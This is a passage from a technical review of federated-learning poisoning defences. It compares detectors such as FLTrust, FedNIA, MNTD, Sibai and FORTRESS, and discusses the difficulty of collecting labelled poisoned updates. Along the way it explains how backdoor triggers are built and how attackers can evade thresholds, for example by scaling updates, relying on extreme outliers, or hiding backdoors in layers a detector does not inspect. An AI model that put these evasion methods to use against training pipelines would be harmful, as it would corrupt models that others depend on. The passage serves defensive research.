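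The tests also favoured the detector because its training data closely matched the task the clients were learning: Li and colleagues used the test portion of each dataset as their public data.

### Why a mean threshold always rejects someone

Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the reconstruction errors in a round and $\bar e$ their mean. By the definition of the mean,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - \bar e) = 0 .$$

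The differences between the errors and their mean add up to zero, so if any error is below the mean, at least one other must be above it. So unless all the errors are exactly equal, at least one client has an error above the mean and the server rejects that client, even if nobody is attacking.

In practice the server rejects many more than one client. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) point out in *FL-CLEANER* that a mean threshold flags almost half the clients when there is no attacker.

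The rule works well only when there are many attackers and their errors are large. Suppose the errors of honest clients are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and each attacker has an error of 10. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the mean error is 3.7, which separates the two groups perfectly. With one attacker, the mean is 1.09, and the server rejects the attacker along with about 41% of the honest clients. Li and colleagues used at least 20 attackers per round in their main tests. They also trained with no attackers and reported a negligible loss of accuracy, presumably because the remaining clients held enough similar data to make up for those the server rejected.

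A mean threshold can also be too high. If 70 honest clients have errors of about 1, while 20 attackers have errors of 5 and another 10 have errors of 100, the 10 extreme attackers raise the mean to about 11.7, and the other 20 pass.

*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks (2025)* proposes an autoencoder that the server trains on client models it considers reliable. The method still rejects any model with an above-average error.

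Ben Ghali and colleagues look for a gap instead. The server sorts the clients by error and accepts the one with the lowest. It keeps accepting the next client as long as the difference from the last one is no more than

$$\delta = \lambda\,(e_{\max} - e_{\min}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$ in their tests. If honest clients have closely spaced errors between 1 and 2 and attackers have errors between 10 and 11, then $\delta = 3$, and the server stops at the gap of 8. If there is no large gap, it accepts everyone.

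The FL-CLEANER experiments used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. In one of the two data splits, each client had only two classes. FL-CLEANER caught every attacker under four untargeted attacks and rejected fewer than 1% of honest clients when there were no attackers. But $\delta$ grows with the largest error, so an extreme attacker can still prevent a milder one from being caught.

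### Weighting clients by agreement with the server

The server can also skip the autoencoder and train on its own clean data in every round. In FLTrust, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) have the server start from the current global model, as a client would, and compute an update $\Delta_0$ from a small set of server-held data. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

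$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

An update that points away from the server's update gets no weight, which counters sign flipping. Rescaling counters model replacement because multiplying an update by 100 no longer increases its effect.

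With a server update of (1, 0), the ordinary clients from the earlier example get trust scores of 0.995 or 1. The malicious client, which sent (0.9, 0.3), gets 0.95, and the honest client with unusual data, which sent (0.2, 0.9), gets 0.22. FLTrust keeps the unusual client but gives it only 3.5% of the total weight. The attacker gets 15.4%, slightly more than the 14.3% it would get if all seven clients counted equally. FLTrust therefore limits this attacker's influence by scaling its update, but does not identify it as malicious.

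Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets and report that fewer than 100 server-held examples were enough. On one version of MNIST, its error rate was 0.04 under every attack they tried, while an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90. Because the reference comes from the server, FLTrust doesn't need a benign majority. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that holds for any number of malicious clients. However, the proof assumes that the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID data. In their experiments, FLTrust worked as long as the server's data didn't differ too much from the clients' combined data.

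### Comparing activations instead of parameters

Two models can have quite different parameters and still process inputs in much the same way. Some designers therefore look at activations, the outputs of a network's neurons when it receives an input.

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, train a reference model on public data and record the activations of its last convolutional layer. They then fit an auditor to these records. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around the examples it receives and flags whatever lies outside. (MNTD, a meta-classifier for labelled models, also has a one-class version.) To check a client, the server runs the client's model on held-out public data and counts the percentage of inputs, $h_i$, for which the auditor flags the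 result. It rejects the client if

$$h_i > h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert ,$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the percentages that the auditor flags for the clean reference model on its training data and on held-out data. Raza and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. This threshold doesn't depend on the other clients, so it doesn't force the server to reject anyone or require most clients to be honest.

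In the test on recognising activities from motion sensors, the rejection threshold was 30%. Honest clients scored between 10% and 24%, and the attacker scored between 81% and 100% across eight attacks. On heart recordings, the threshold was 25%, honest clients scored up to 22.1%, and the attacker scored between 48% and 100%. The auditor classified 94% of individual samples correctly on the first task and 99% on the second. But the tests used only three clients, one of them malicious, and none of the eight attacks planted a trigger. The honest clients' data was also only mildly uneven, with each client having 40–50% fewer examples of one class, yet one honest client in the heart test still came within three percentage points of rejection.

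*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) avoids the need for public data by running the models on random noise. In each round, the server feeds 100 noise inputs to the global model, averages the activations in every layer, and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct these averages. It then computes the same averages for each client's model and measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing them. Because the reference is the global model, FedNIA assumes that earlier rounds have not poisoned it. The autoencoder also learns nothing about how much honest clients differ from one another, so the error threshold has to allow for those differences. Hallaji and colleagues set it two standard deviations above the round's mean error.

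If the errors of honest clients followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag only about 2% of them, far fewer than a threshold set at the mean. Hallaji and colleagues justify the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of the errors can lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above their mean. For $\lambda = 2$, at most a fifth of the errors can lie that far above the mean, whether they come from malicious or honest clients, so the threshold also limits how many attackers the server can reject.

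Suppose 40 honest clients each have an error of 1 and ten attackers each have an error of 101. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 40, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 101. No attacker exceeds it, so all ten pass. If the attackers' errors varied, the server could reject at most nine of them.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on three image datasets with 50 clients, 2–20% of them malicious. It ranked first overall against several other aggregation methods, but its lead over one of them for backdoors, and over FLAME for label flipping, was not statistically significant. At the 20% setting, the threshold cannot remove every attacker, so any remaining protection must have come partly from averaging. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 would let the server reject up to half the clients, but it produced many more false alarms in their tests.

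### Clients that train the detector themselves

All these systems rely on a server or another trusted party to build the detector. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the clients build it themselves and coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Each client trains a model on a public dataset and records nine statistics about the gradients in each batch, such as their mean, range and length. The client summarises each statistic with five numbers, for a total of 45 per training run, and repeats the run to collect enough examples.

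The client then fits an isolation forest to these examples, which splits the data at random and flags points that only a few splits can separate from the rest. The clients vote on which forest to use as the shared detector, and accept an update only if more than half of them report that it passes.

Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on telling cats from dogs, with 50 to 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious. The malicious clients relabeled some dog pictures as cats, which affected 35% of their data. In runs of at least six epochs, FIDELIS's judge caught about 95–100% of malicious updates, but its F1 score was only about 70–75%. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 20–30% of honest updates. The global model still stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% of clients malicious. Losing some honest clients probably did little harm because the model started from a pretrained network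 and the clients drew many of their pictures from a shared pool.

The vote also has a weakness. Clients test each candidate judge only on clean public data, and a judge passes if it reports no anomaly. A judge that accepts every update, the kind a malicious client would submit, would therefore pass.

### Honest clients that don't resemble the clean examples

Central training uses data from every class at once, so the clean examples include no update from a client whose data contains only two digits. An honest client of that kind may therefore get a large reconstruction error.

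Li and colleagues support their claim that this difference is small with two plots of the encoder's output, one for added noise and one for sign flipping. Both attacks change an update drastically. Ben Ghali and colleagues studied a different system, the autoencoder detector FedCAM, which FL-CLEANER later extended. They found that honest clients with the most unusual data often had errors similar to those of attackers.

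FL-CLEANER is designed to give its autoencoder more varied clean examples. The server trains on as few as 250 images and records activations over ten epochs, after ten warm-up epochs when the activations are still too noisy. In each epoch it subtracts a central value from the activations, so the autoencoder learns how they vary around that value. Ben Ghali and colleagues report a low false alarm rate, which suggests that this helps, at least on two simple image datasets where the server's images came from the same source as the clients' data.

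The server could instead learn from real client updates, as Li and colleagues did in 2019. Those updates reflect the effects of non-IID data, but some may have come from an attacker. A defender can also train on uneven portions of its own data to imitate unusual clients, but this would work only if the defender could guess how the real clients' data differ.

### Poisoned models that resemble clean ones

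A low reconstruction error shows only that an update follows the patterns in the clean examples. In the two-parameter example, an autoencoder that rebuilds any point on the line would perfectly rebuild (20, 10), a clean update scaled by ten, and (−2, −1), a clean update with its sign flipped. A real autoencoder is nonlinear and can learn that clean updates occupy only part of the line, but its training doesn't require it to give every harmful update a large error.

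Shortening the updates can also hide a backdoor. If an attacker concentrates it in a few layers, as Subramanian and colleagues did, a detector that uses weights only from another layer will miss it.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker whose updates stay close to normal can't do much damage. They show, for linear regression, that the effect of malicious updates depends on how much noise the attackers add and how much weight they have in the average. The argument is reasonable for untargeted attacks in a single round, but less convincing for backdoors, which don't have to lower accuracy and can build up over many rounds. Raza and colleagues concede that their detector would miss small amounts of poison, which could add up if many clients colluded.

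Li and colleagues' system neither clips updates, as DeepSight does, nor rescales them, as FLTrust does, so any update that passes the filter enters the average at full size.

Backdoors can still leave signs in a model's behaviour on clean inputs. Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER against two backdoor attacks on each of two datasets. On MNIST, FL-CLEANER reduced the success rate of a distributed trigger from 95.4% to 0.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced the success rate of Neurotoxin from 100% to 0.3%. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest training changes little. The other two tests are less informative because the backdoors succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence.

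## How is a detector trained on labelled clean and poisoned models?

A clean-only detector can learn how honest updates vary, but not which departures from them do harm. A supervised detector can learn that too, from labelled shadow models. The process has four steps:

1. The defender trains many shadow models, some honestly and some with a backdoor or another attack. It gives each model $f_i$ a label $b_i$, which is 0 for clean and 1 for poisoned.
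2. It turns each model into a list of numbers of fixed length, $\mathcal{F}(f_i)$, known as the model's features. These can be some of the parameters, distances to a reference model, or the model's outputs on test inputs.
3. It trains a meta-classifier to predict the labels from the features.
4. During federated training, the server computes the same features for every incoming update. It rejects the updates that the meta-classifier rates as probably poisoned, or gives them less weight.

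In the third step, the meta-classifier outputs a probability $p_i$ that model $i$ is poisoned, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_i \big[\,b_i \log p_i + (1-b_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

A poisoned shadow model adds 0.11 to this sum if the detector gives it a 0.9 probability of being poisoned, and 2.30 if the detector gives it a probability of 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on training.

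The meta-classifier will use any difference, even an accidental one, between the clean and poisoned shadow models. If the defender trained every poisoned shadow model for longer than the clean ones, the meta-classifier could reach a perfect score by detecting training length, and would then be useless on real clients' models.

### What malicious examples add

The earlier example with seven clients shows where labels can help. Five ordinary clients sent updates close to (1, 0), an honest client with unusual data sent (0.2, 0.9), and the attacker sent (0.9, 0.3). No cut-off on distance from the median could remove only the attacker.

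The two parameters of each update add up to between 0.9 and 1.1 for the ordinary clients, 1.1 for the unusual client, and 1.2 for the attacker. A rule that flags any sum above 1.15 catches the attacker and keeps all six honest clients. But the honest updates alone give no reason to measure the sum. A classifier needs malicious examples to learn to use it, and some unusual honest examples to learn that a large second parameter is harmless by itself.

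Real updates have millions of parameters, and clean ones differ from each other in many ways. A detector trained only on clean updates has to allow for all of these differences, while a classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned updates can learn to ignore those unrelated to poisoning.

A boundary fitted to one attack can be worse than a crude distance score at stopping another. In the same example, suppose a client sends (−1, 0), an ordinary update with its sign flipped. Its coordinates sum to −1, so it passes the new rule easily, but the old score would have caught it because its distance from the median is 2. Designers therefore try to train on a wide range of attacks.

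### Sampling backdoors at random

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed MNTD to check finished models, such as those downloaded from an online marketplace, for backdoors (also called Trojans). The defender needs a small clean dataset for the same task and must be able to run the suspect model on inputs of its choice and see the output probabilities. It doesn't need the model's parameters or training data.

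The defender doesn't know which trigger the attacker chose, so MNTD trains its poisoned shadow models on randomly chosen triggers. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. They describe a trigger by a mask $m$, which is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, a pattern $t$, and a transparency $\alpha$. An input $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,x\big),$$

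and its label becomes the attacker's target, $y_t$. In this formula a larger $\alpha$ makes the trigger fainter. Take a pixel with brightness 0.8 and a trigger value of 0.2. Outside the mask the pixel stays at 0.8. Inside it, the pixel becomes 0.2 if $\alpha = 0$, and 0.74 if $\alpha = 0.9$.

The same formula therefore describes both a solid patch, which has a small mask and no transparency, and a blended pattern, which has a mask over the whole image and high transparency. For sound recordings, the mask covers a stretch of time.

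For each poisoned shadow model, the defender randomly draws the trigger's mask, pattern and transparency, a target label, and the share $p$ of the data to poison. It copies that share of its clean examples, applies the trigger to the copies, adds them to the dataset and trains the model on the combined data.

Xu and colleagues made 2,048 poisoned and 2,048 clean shadow models for each task. For images, they used a pattern over the whole picture for a fifth of the poisoned models and a randomly placed square patch, from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, for the rest. The share of poisoned data ranged from 5% to 50%.

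### Tuning the test inputs together with the classifier

MNTD's features are the shadow model's outputs on a few test inputs, or queries. If $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ is the set of queries, the features of model $f_i$ are its outputs joined end to end:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,f_i(x_k)\,\big].$$

Ten queries and ten classes give a list of 100 probabilities. The meta-classifier is a small two-layer neural network that takes this list as input.

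Most inputs make poor queries because a backdoored model behaves normally on nearly all of them. For example, clean and poisoned models will both classify a clear picture of a 3 as "3" with high confidence, which doesn't help the meta-classifier tell them apart. An odd picture that shares a few pixels with many possible triggers is more useful, because clean models may spread their probability over several classes while poisoned ones favour a single class.

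The defender doesn't have to guess what such a picture looks like. In query tuning, it adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters $\theta$ at the same time:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\ b_i\big),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathrm{META}$ is the meta-classifier. The queries start as random noise. The defender owns the shadow models, so it can trace the error back through the meta-classifier and the shadow models to each query, and nudge the query in the direction that reduces the error. Once training is over, it needs only the suspect model's outputs on the finished queries. Checking a digit classifier takes about 2.6 milliseconds.

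Text is made of separate words and can't be adjusted in this way, so for film reviews Xu and colleagues tuned the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model.

### How much the poisoned examples improved MNTD

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each original training set and the defender a separate 2%. On CIFAR-10, the defender had 1,000 images, and its clean shadow models classified only 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. Shadow models can therefore be much less accurate than the models under inspection and still be useful for training a detector.

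Xu and colleagues also built a version of MNTD from clean shadow models alone, with the same kind of two-layer network and its own tuned queries. Comparing the two versions is a fairly direct test of what the poisoned examples contribute. The table gives the AUC of both on backdoors from the same family as those in training, but Xu and colleagues excluded the attacker's exact settings from training. A local trigger is a patch in an image, a short stretch of a recording or of a household's electricity readings, or a phrase of one or two words. A blended trigger covers the whole input.

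| Task | Local trigger, clean-only | Local trigger, jumbo | Blended trigger, clean-only | Blended trigger, jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.50 or less | 0.89 | – | – |

Jumbo learning averages 0.97. The version trained only on clean models did nearly as well on electricity use, but did no better than guessing on film reviews and on digits with a blended trigger.

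Xu and colleagues don't explain this failure. One likely reason is the training goal of the clean-only version, which is to push the scores of clean shadow models above a threshold while making that threshold as high as possible. Training therefore tunes the queries so that clean models score well on them, but it doesn't favour queries on which poisoned models would score badly.

The comparison is good evidence that malicious examples help when the detector must also choose its own test inputs. It is weaker evidence about detectors trained only on clean models using suitable hand-picked features, such as the activation-based features of Ben Ghali and colleagues.

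MNTD also beat Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector for whole models, on every image and speech task. Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut from all classes to a single target class. It scored at least 0.90 on digits and spoken commands, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10.

These results don't carry over directly to a federated server. The clean models in each of these tests shared one training set and differed only in their random starting values, so MNTD was never tested on an honest model trained only on, say, 3s and 8s. The models were also fully trained, whereas a federated server has to judge a model after brief local training, in a round when the global model may still be poor.

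### From finished models to client updates

Quan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection*, applied the idea to client updates. Their server holds 5% of the training data, and no client uses this portion. The server stamps triggers on copies of these images, trains local models on the clean and the stamped images as clients would, and labels the resulting models as clean or poisoned. It then trains a detector on the labelled models before federated training begins.

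In each round the server runs the detector on every returned model and adds only the accepted ones to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{j\ \text{accepted}} (w_t^j - w_t).$$

Here $w_t^j$ is the model that client $j$ returns, $k$ is the number of clients in the round, and $\eta$ is the server's step size. The server divides by all $k$ clients even when it rejects some. If it rejects 20 of 100, the global model moves only 80% as far as it would if the server averaged over the 80 it kept. False alarms therefore slow training as well as removing data.

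The detector classifies a model from its parameters, so it needs no test inputs. It uses only one convolutional layer, which Quan and colleagues picked at random from ResNet-18, the image network that the clients were training. This keeps the detector small, but it could miss a backdoor in the other layers. The detector has four fully connected layers with 256, 128, 128 and 2 neurons.

The paper is vague on two points that anyone rebuilding the system would need to settle. Quan and colleagues describe the training examples as updates, but in their algorithm the detector receives the returned model. This matters because a returned model changes whenever the global model does, while the update, its difference from the global model, may stay much the same. The printed training objective also contains no labels, so minimizing it would only lower the detector's output on every example. Quan and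 colleagues presumably used cross-entropy or a similar loss.

Their main experiment had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ran for 100 rounds. The attackers stamped all of their training images and then multiplied the resulting update by 10, 50, 75 or 100. The table gives the range over these four factors.

| Dataset | AUC | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 10–12% | 91% |
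| MNIST | 0.96–0.97 | 10–12% | 96% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.96–0.98 | 10–12% | 93–94% |

With ten classes, chance alone would give a success rate of about 10%. An AUC of 0.96 means that 4% of the 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a malicious and an honest client, or 64 pairs, are in the wrong order. Every attacker could score below about three honest clients, or a single attacker could score below 64 of them.

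In this experiment, the server trained the detector using a watermark patch as the trigger, while the attackers used random patterns in the corners of the image. Quan and colleagues tested the same trigger for both the server and the attackers only on MNIST, where the AUC was 0.99 for the watermark, 0.99 for the corner patterns and 1.00 for a blended pattern.

An update that an attacker has multiplied by at least ten could be easy to recognise from its length alone. The AUC hardly changed between factors of 10 and 100, which could mean that the detector relied on something other than length, or that a tenfold increase was already enough to reveal the attack. A row for unscaled updates would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

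Another of their experiments makes length a less likely explanation. The server rejected every model more than a distance of 20 from the global model, and most honest models were within this limit. An attacker could train the backdoor so gently that the poisoned model was less than 1 from the global model, then scale it up while staying within the limit. Under these conditions on CIFAR-10, once attackers made up more than 30% of the clients, the backdoor got past all six rival defences, including Li and colleagues' clean-only autoencoder, but Quan and colleagues' detector still stopped it. Their detector doesn't need an honest majority because it classifies each model separately.

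The server trains the detector only once, although the global model keeps changing afterwards. This seems to have done little harm to detection over 100 rounds. Between rounds 10 and 100, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.974 to 0.955 on MNIST, but rose from 0.957 to 0.980 on SVHN.

The experiments don't establish how the detector treats unusual honest clients. Quan and colleagues divided each dataset among 100 clients and don't mention dividing it unevenly. If their server's clean examples came from balanced data, the detector, like an autoencoder that learns from central training, would have had no examples of honest models trained on unbalanced data.

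### Distances to the global model, slice by slice

*Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) addresses non-IID clients by including uneven client data in the simulated training rounds that produce its labelled models. It represents each client's model by how far that model has moved from the global one, rather than by its raw parameters.

The server splits the model's parameters into slices and treats each slice separately, which can reveal changes that a single distance for the whole model would hide. Suppose a model has three slices, and an honest client moves each one a distance of 1 from the global model. The total distance is √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73. An attacker who moves the first two slices by 0.5 and the last by 1.58 gets the same total, but the attacker's last slice has moved much further than the honest client's.

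Each slice may still contain many parameters, so Sibai shortens it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most and describes each example by its position along them. The server fits a separate PCA for each slice before training starts. It then computes the Euclidean and cosine distances between each shortened slice and the same slice of the global model, and joins the results for all slices into one vector.

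PCA keeps the directions along which the examples vary most, whether or not that variation separates clean models from poisoned ones. It could therefore discard the signal of a faint backdoor.

### Twin networks and the triplet loss

Sibai learns to compare two models' vectors before it labels any of them. It uses a Siamese network, a pair of identical networks with the same parameters. Each network converts one model's vector into a new list of 512 numbers. Götz and colleagues want honest models to be close to the global model in this space and poisoned models to be far from it.

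Training uses three models at a time. The anchor is the fixed point of comparison, the positive is an example that should lie near it, and the negative is an example that should lie far from it. The usual triplet loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert g(a)-g(p)\rVert - \lVert g(a)-g(n)\rVert + \mu\big),$$

where $g$ is the twin network, $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, positive and negative, and $\mu$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least $\mu$.

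With a margin of 1, a positive at distance 0.5 and a negative at distance 1.2, the loss is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3, so training keeps pulling the positive in and pushing the negative out. If the negative reaches a distance of 1.6 while the positive stays at 0.5, the expression is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

Sibai uses global models as anchors. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, each training pass uses every anchor and draws the positives and negatives at random from the clients' models. The positives are evidently the benign models, since the aim is to push the malicious ones away.

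Once the twin networks have converged, Götz and colleagues train a second, much smaller network with four layers. It takes the distance between the twins' outputs and returns the probability that one of the two models being compared is malicious. In effect, it learns the threshold during training, whereas an unsupervised detector has to set it from the current round alone.

If both models in a pair come from clients, the server can't tell from a high probability which one to reject. Comparing each client's model with the global model avoids this problem, as long as earlier rounds haven't poisoned the global model.

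### Why comparing models may need fewer examples

Siamese networks are a standard tool in few-shot learning, where a classifier learns from only a few examples of each class. Götz and colleagues also describe Sibai as few-shot learning.

This is partly because the same models can form many comparisons. A simulated round with 11 benign and 9 malicious models gives an ordinary classifier 20 labelled examples. Pairing each benign model with each malicious one, with the global model as anchor, gives 11 × 9 = 99 triplets from the same round.

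Comparing models with the global model can also reduce the number of examples Sibai needs of each attack. A classifier with a separate class for each attack needs enough examples to learn what each one looks like, whereas Sibai has to learn only which kinds of distance from the global model are suspicious. If a pixel patch and a blended pattern both disturb the last few layers, for example, what the twin networks learn from one will help them detect the other.

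But 99 triplets from one round contain only nine poisoned models, so they carry far less information than 99 independent examples would. The sharing also works only if different attacks leave similar traces. Götz and colleagues trained Sibai on almost 10,000 models, with hundreds of malicious examples of every attack, so its detection scores don't show how few would have been enough.

### Sibai's results on familiar attacks

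Götz and colleagues tested Sibai in new simulated federations on the five attacks they had trained it on: a pixel patch, a blended pattern, a semantic feature, edge-case inputs (aeroplanes of one airline, labelled as trucks), and random label flipping, which is untargeted. They report that it had a higher F1 score than eight recent defences and was better at preventing poisoning.

The *Supplementary Material for Sibai* details ten of the tests, in which each client's data was mildly skewed towards one class. When half of the attackers' training data was poisoned, Sibai detected every malicious model and flagged no honest ones. When the attackers poisoned less, down to 4% for the blended pattern and the semantic feature, it missed one malicious model in one test and still flagged no honest ones. That model's backdoor never worked in the global model.

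The attack success rate for the edge-case inputs was 13.8% in one of these tests, even though the server had removed every attacker. Some of the aeroplanes in those inputs are hard to recognise, and a clean model also misclassifies them as trucks.

Each of the ten tests was small. In the test where the detector missed an attacker, it caught 8/9 of them, so there were nine malicious models and presumably 11 honest ones, as in the training rounds. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest models would flag none of 11 about 31% of the time. But it would be very unlikely to get through all ten tests without flagging an honest model, if the honest models differed between tests.

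Sibai takes about five seconds to check a round of 20 models, roughly as long as Krum takes in the same setup.

### Classifying the attack as well as detecting it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained FORTRESS, the detector in *Resisting Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Distance and Trust Assessment*, to identify which attack a client is using. They simulated federated training under 11 kinds of attack, with data spread unevenly across clients, and labelled each client's update as benign or with the name of its attack.

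Like FLTrust, FORTRESS compares clients with a reference that the server trains on its own data. It uses 12 measures instead of FLTrust's single cosine and applies each to both the models and the updates, which gives 24 numbers per client. The measures include the cosine, several kinds of distance, differences in mean and spread, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution of values into another. An attacker who matches the reference in direction may still differ from it in how the values are distributed.

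A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each attack and for "benign". In four rounds out of five, the server computes the client's trust from them as

$$\Delta TS = \max\big(0,\ p_{\text{benign}} - \max_a p_a\big),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of attack $a$. It adds this to the trust the client has already earned, and weights the client's update by the total.

This rule can give a client too much trust when the network splits the probability of an attack among several attack types. If the network assigns 40% to benign and 10% to each of six attacks, the client's trust score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A client with 60% for benign and 40% for one attack scores only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though it is less likely to be malicious. Comparing $p_{\text{benign}}$ with the sum of the attack probabilities would avoid this.

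A client's trust score in FORTRESS also never falls. A client that earns 0.5 in each of 40 rounds has a score of 20. If it then attacks, it earns no more trust but keeps the weight that score gives it.

Every fifth round, the server takes the trust scores from a second network instead. Wang and colleagues added this network because the classifier can repeatedly misjudge the same honest client. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends partly on the global model's accuracy. However, a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so this part of the reward does not train the network to give a low trust score to a client that plants one.

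On attacks that were also in its training data, FORTRESS did less well than the other detectors, which had near-perfect scores. It identified label flipping with 98% accuracy on MNIST and 87% on motion-sensor data. Accuracy was 69% for a distributed trigger on the motion-sensor data, and 60% on CIFAR-10 for attackers who average the parameters of a clean and a backdoored model. Part of the gap may come from the harder task, since Wang and colleagues used more attacks and clearly uneven client data. A version trained on fewer attacks misclassified 13% of honest MNIST clients.

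FORTRESS lowers a client's weight instead of rejecting the client, so mistakes of this kind reduce its accuracy only slightly. With no attackers, its global model reached 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.7% for plain averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of clients using an attack designed to keep the cosine similarity high, FORTRESS reached 74%, compared with 60% for FLTrust and 10% for plain averaging.

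## Can labelled sets of clean and malicious models be collected in practice?

MNTD, Sibai, FORTRESS and Quan and colleagues' detector were all trained on attacks that the researchers carried out themselves. None was trained on updates that a real attacker had sent to a working system. Real examples would show what attackers actually do and how varied honest clients are. But to collect them, an operator has to see individual updates, find enough malicious ones and know which they are.

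### Labelling real updates

The server can't see how a client trained its model, and only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. If someone uses the backdoor and gets caught, the operator still has to work out which clients planted it and in which rounds.

Untargeted attacks can go unnoticed too. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack and reaches 78–82% with one. The operator has never seen the 85%, so it assumes the lower figure is the best the model can do. Nakada and colleagues expect falling accuracy to reveal such attacks, which requires knowing what accuracy the model would reach without an attack.

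An operator could take its labels from a detector it already has. Suppose the operator collects a million updates, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and flags 1% of the honest ones. The detector labels 900 malicious updates and 9,990 honest ones as malicious, so only about 8% of its malicious labels are right. A classifier trained on these labels would mostly learn which honest clients the old detector tends to flag.

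Labelling updates by client also introduces errors. If a security team finds that an attacker controls a phone, it may label every update the phone sent as malicious, including clean ones that the attacker sent to build a good record.

Some errors cannot be fixed, because whether an update counts as clean or malicious depends on the client's intent. Suppose an honest client carelessly mislabels a fifth of its photographs, and an attacker deliberately mislabels a fifth of its own in the same way. The honest client's update is benign and the attacker's is poisoned, but the two updates could be identical, and then no classifier could separate them.

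An operator can get reliable labels by attacking its own system from test devices and leaving those updates out of the average. The labelled updates then come from realistic training conditions, but they cover only attacks the operator has thought of. Publishing the collection would also be difficult, since an update can reveal part of a client's training data.

### When the operator can't see the updates

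Google has little chance to collect updates from its keyboard, Gboard, which is one of the largest uses of federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of Google's system. In the older one, phones uploaded gradients, and Google limited what the server could learn from any one phone by using secure aggregation, its successor, Willow, and added noise.

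In the newer system, phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, or enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The operator sees only the results the programs release.

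This leaves the operator with no client updates to label. In principle, a detector trained elsewhere could still run inside the enclave, since a program there may load outside parameters. But the operator would have to publish the program before the phones upload anything, and whatever the program released about individual clients would have to respect the system's privacy guarantee. The design also prevents a compromised phone from sending an arbitrary update, because the phone doesn't control the training, though it can still upload false data.

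Quan and colleagues recognise that their detector needs access to individual updates and suggest enclaves or encrypted computation to ease the privacy concern. They add that fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, is too slow for networks of more than a few layers. These techniques would let a server apply a trained detector to updates it can't read, but they wouldn't provide the labelled examples needed to train one.

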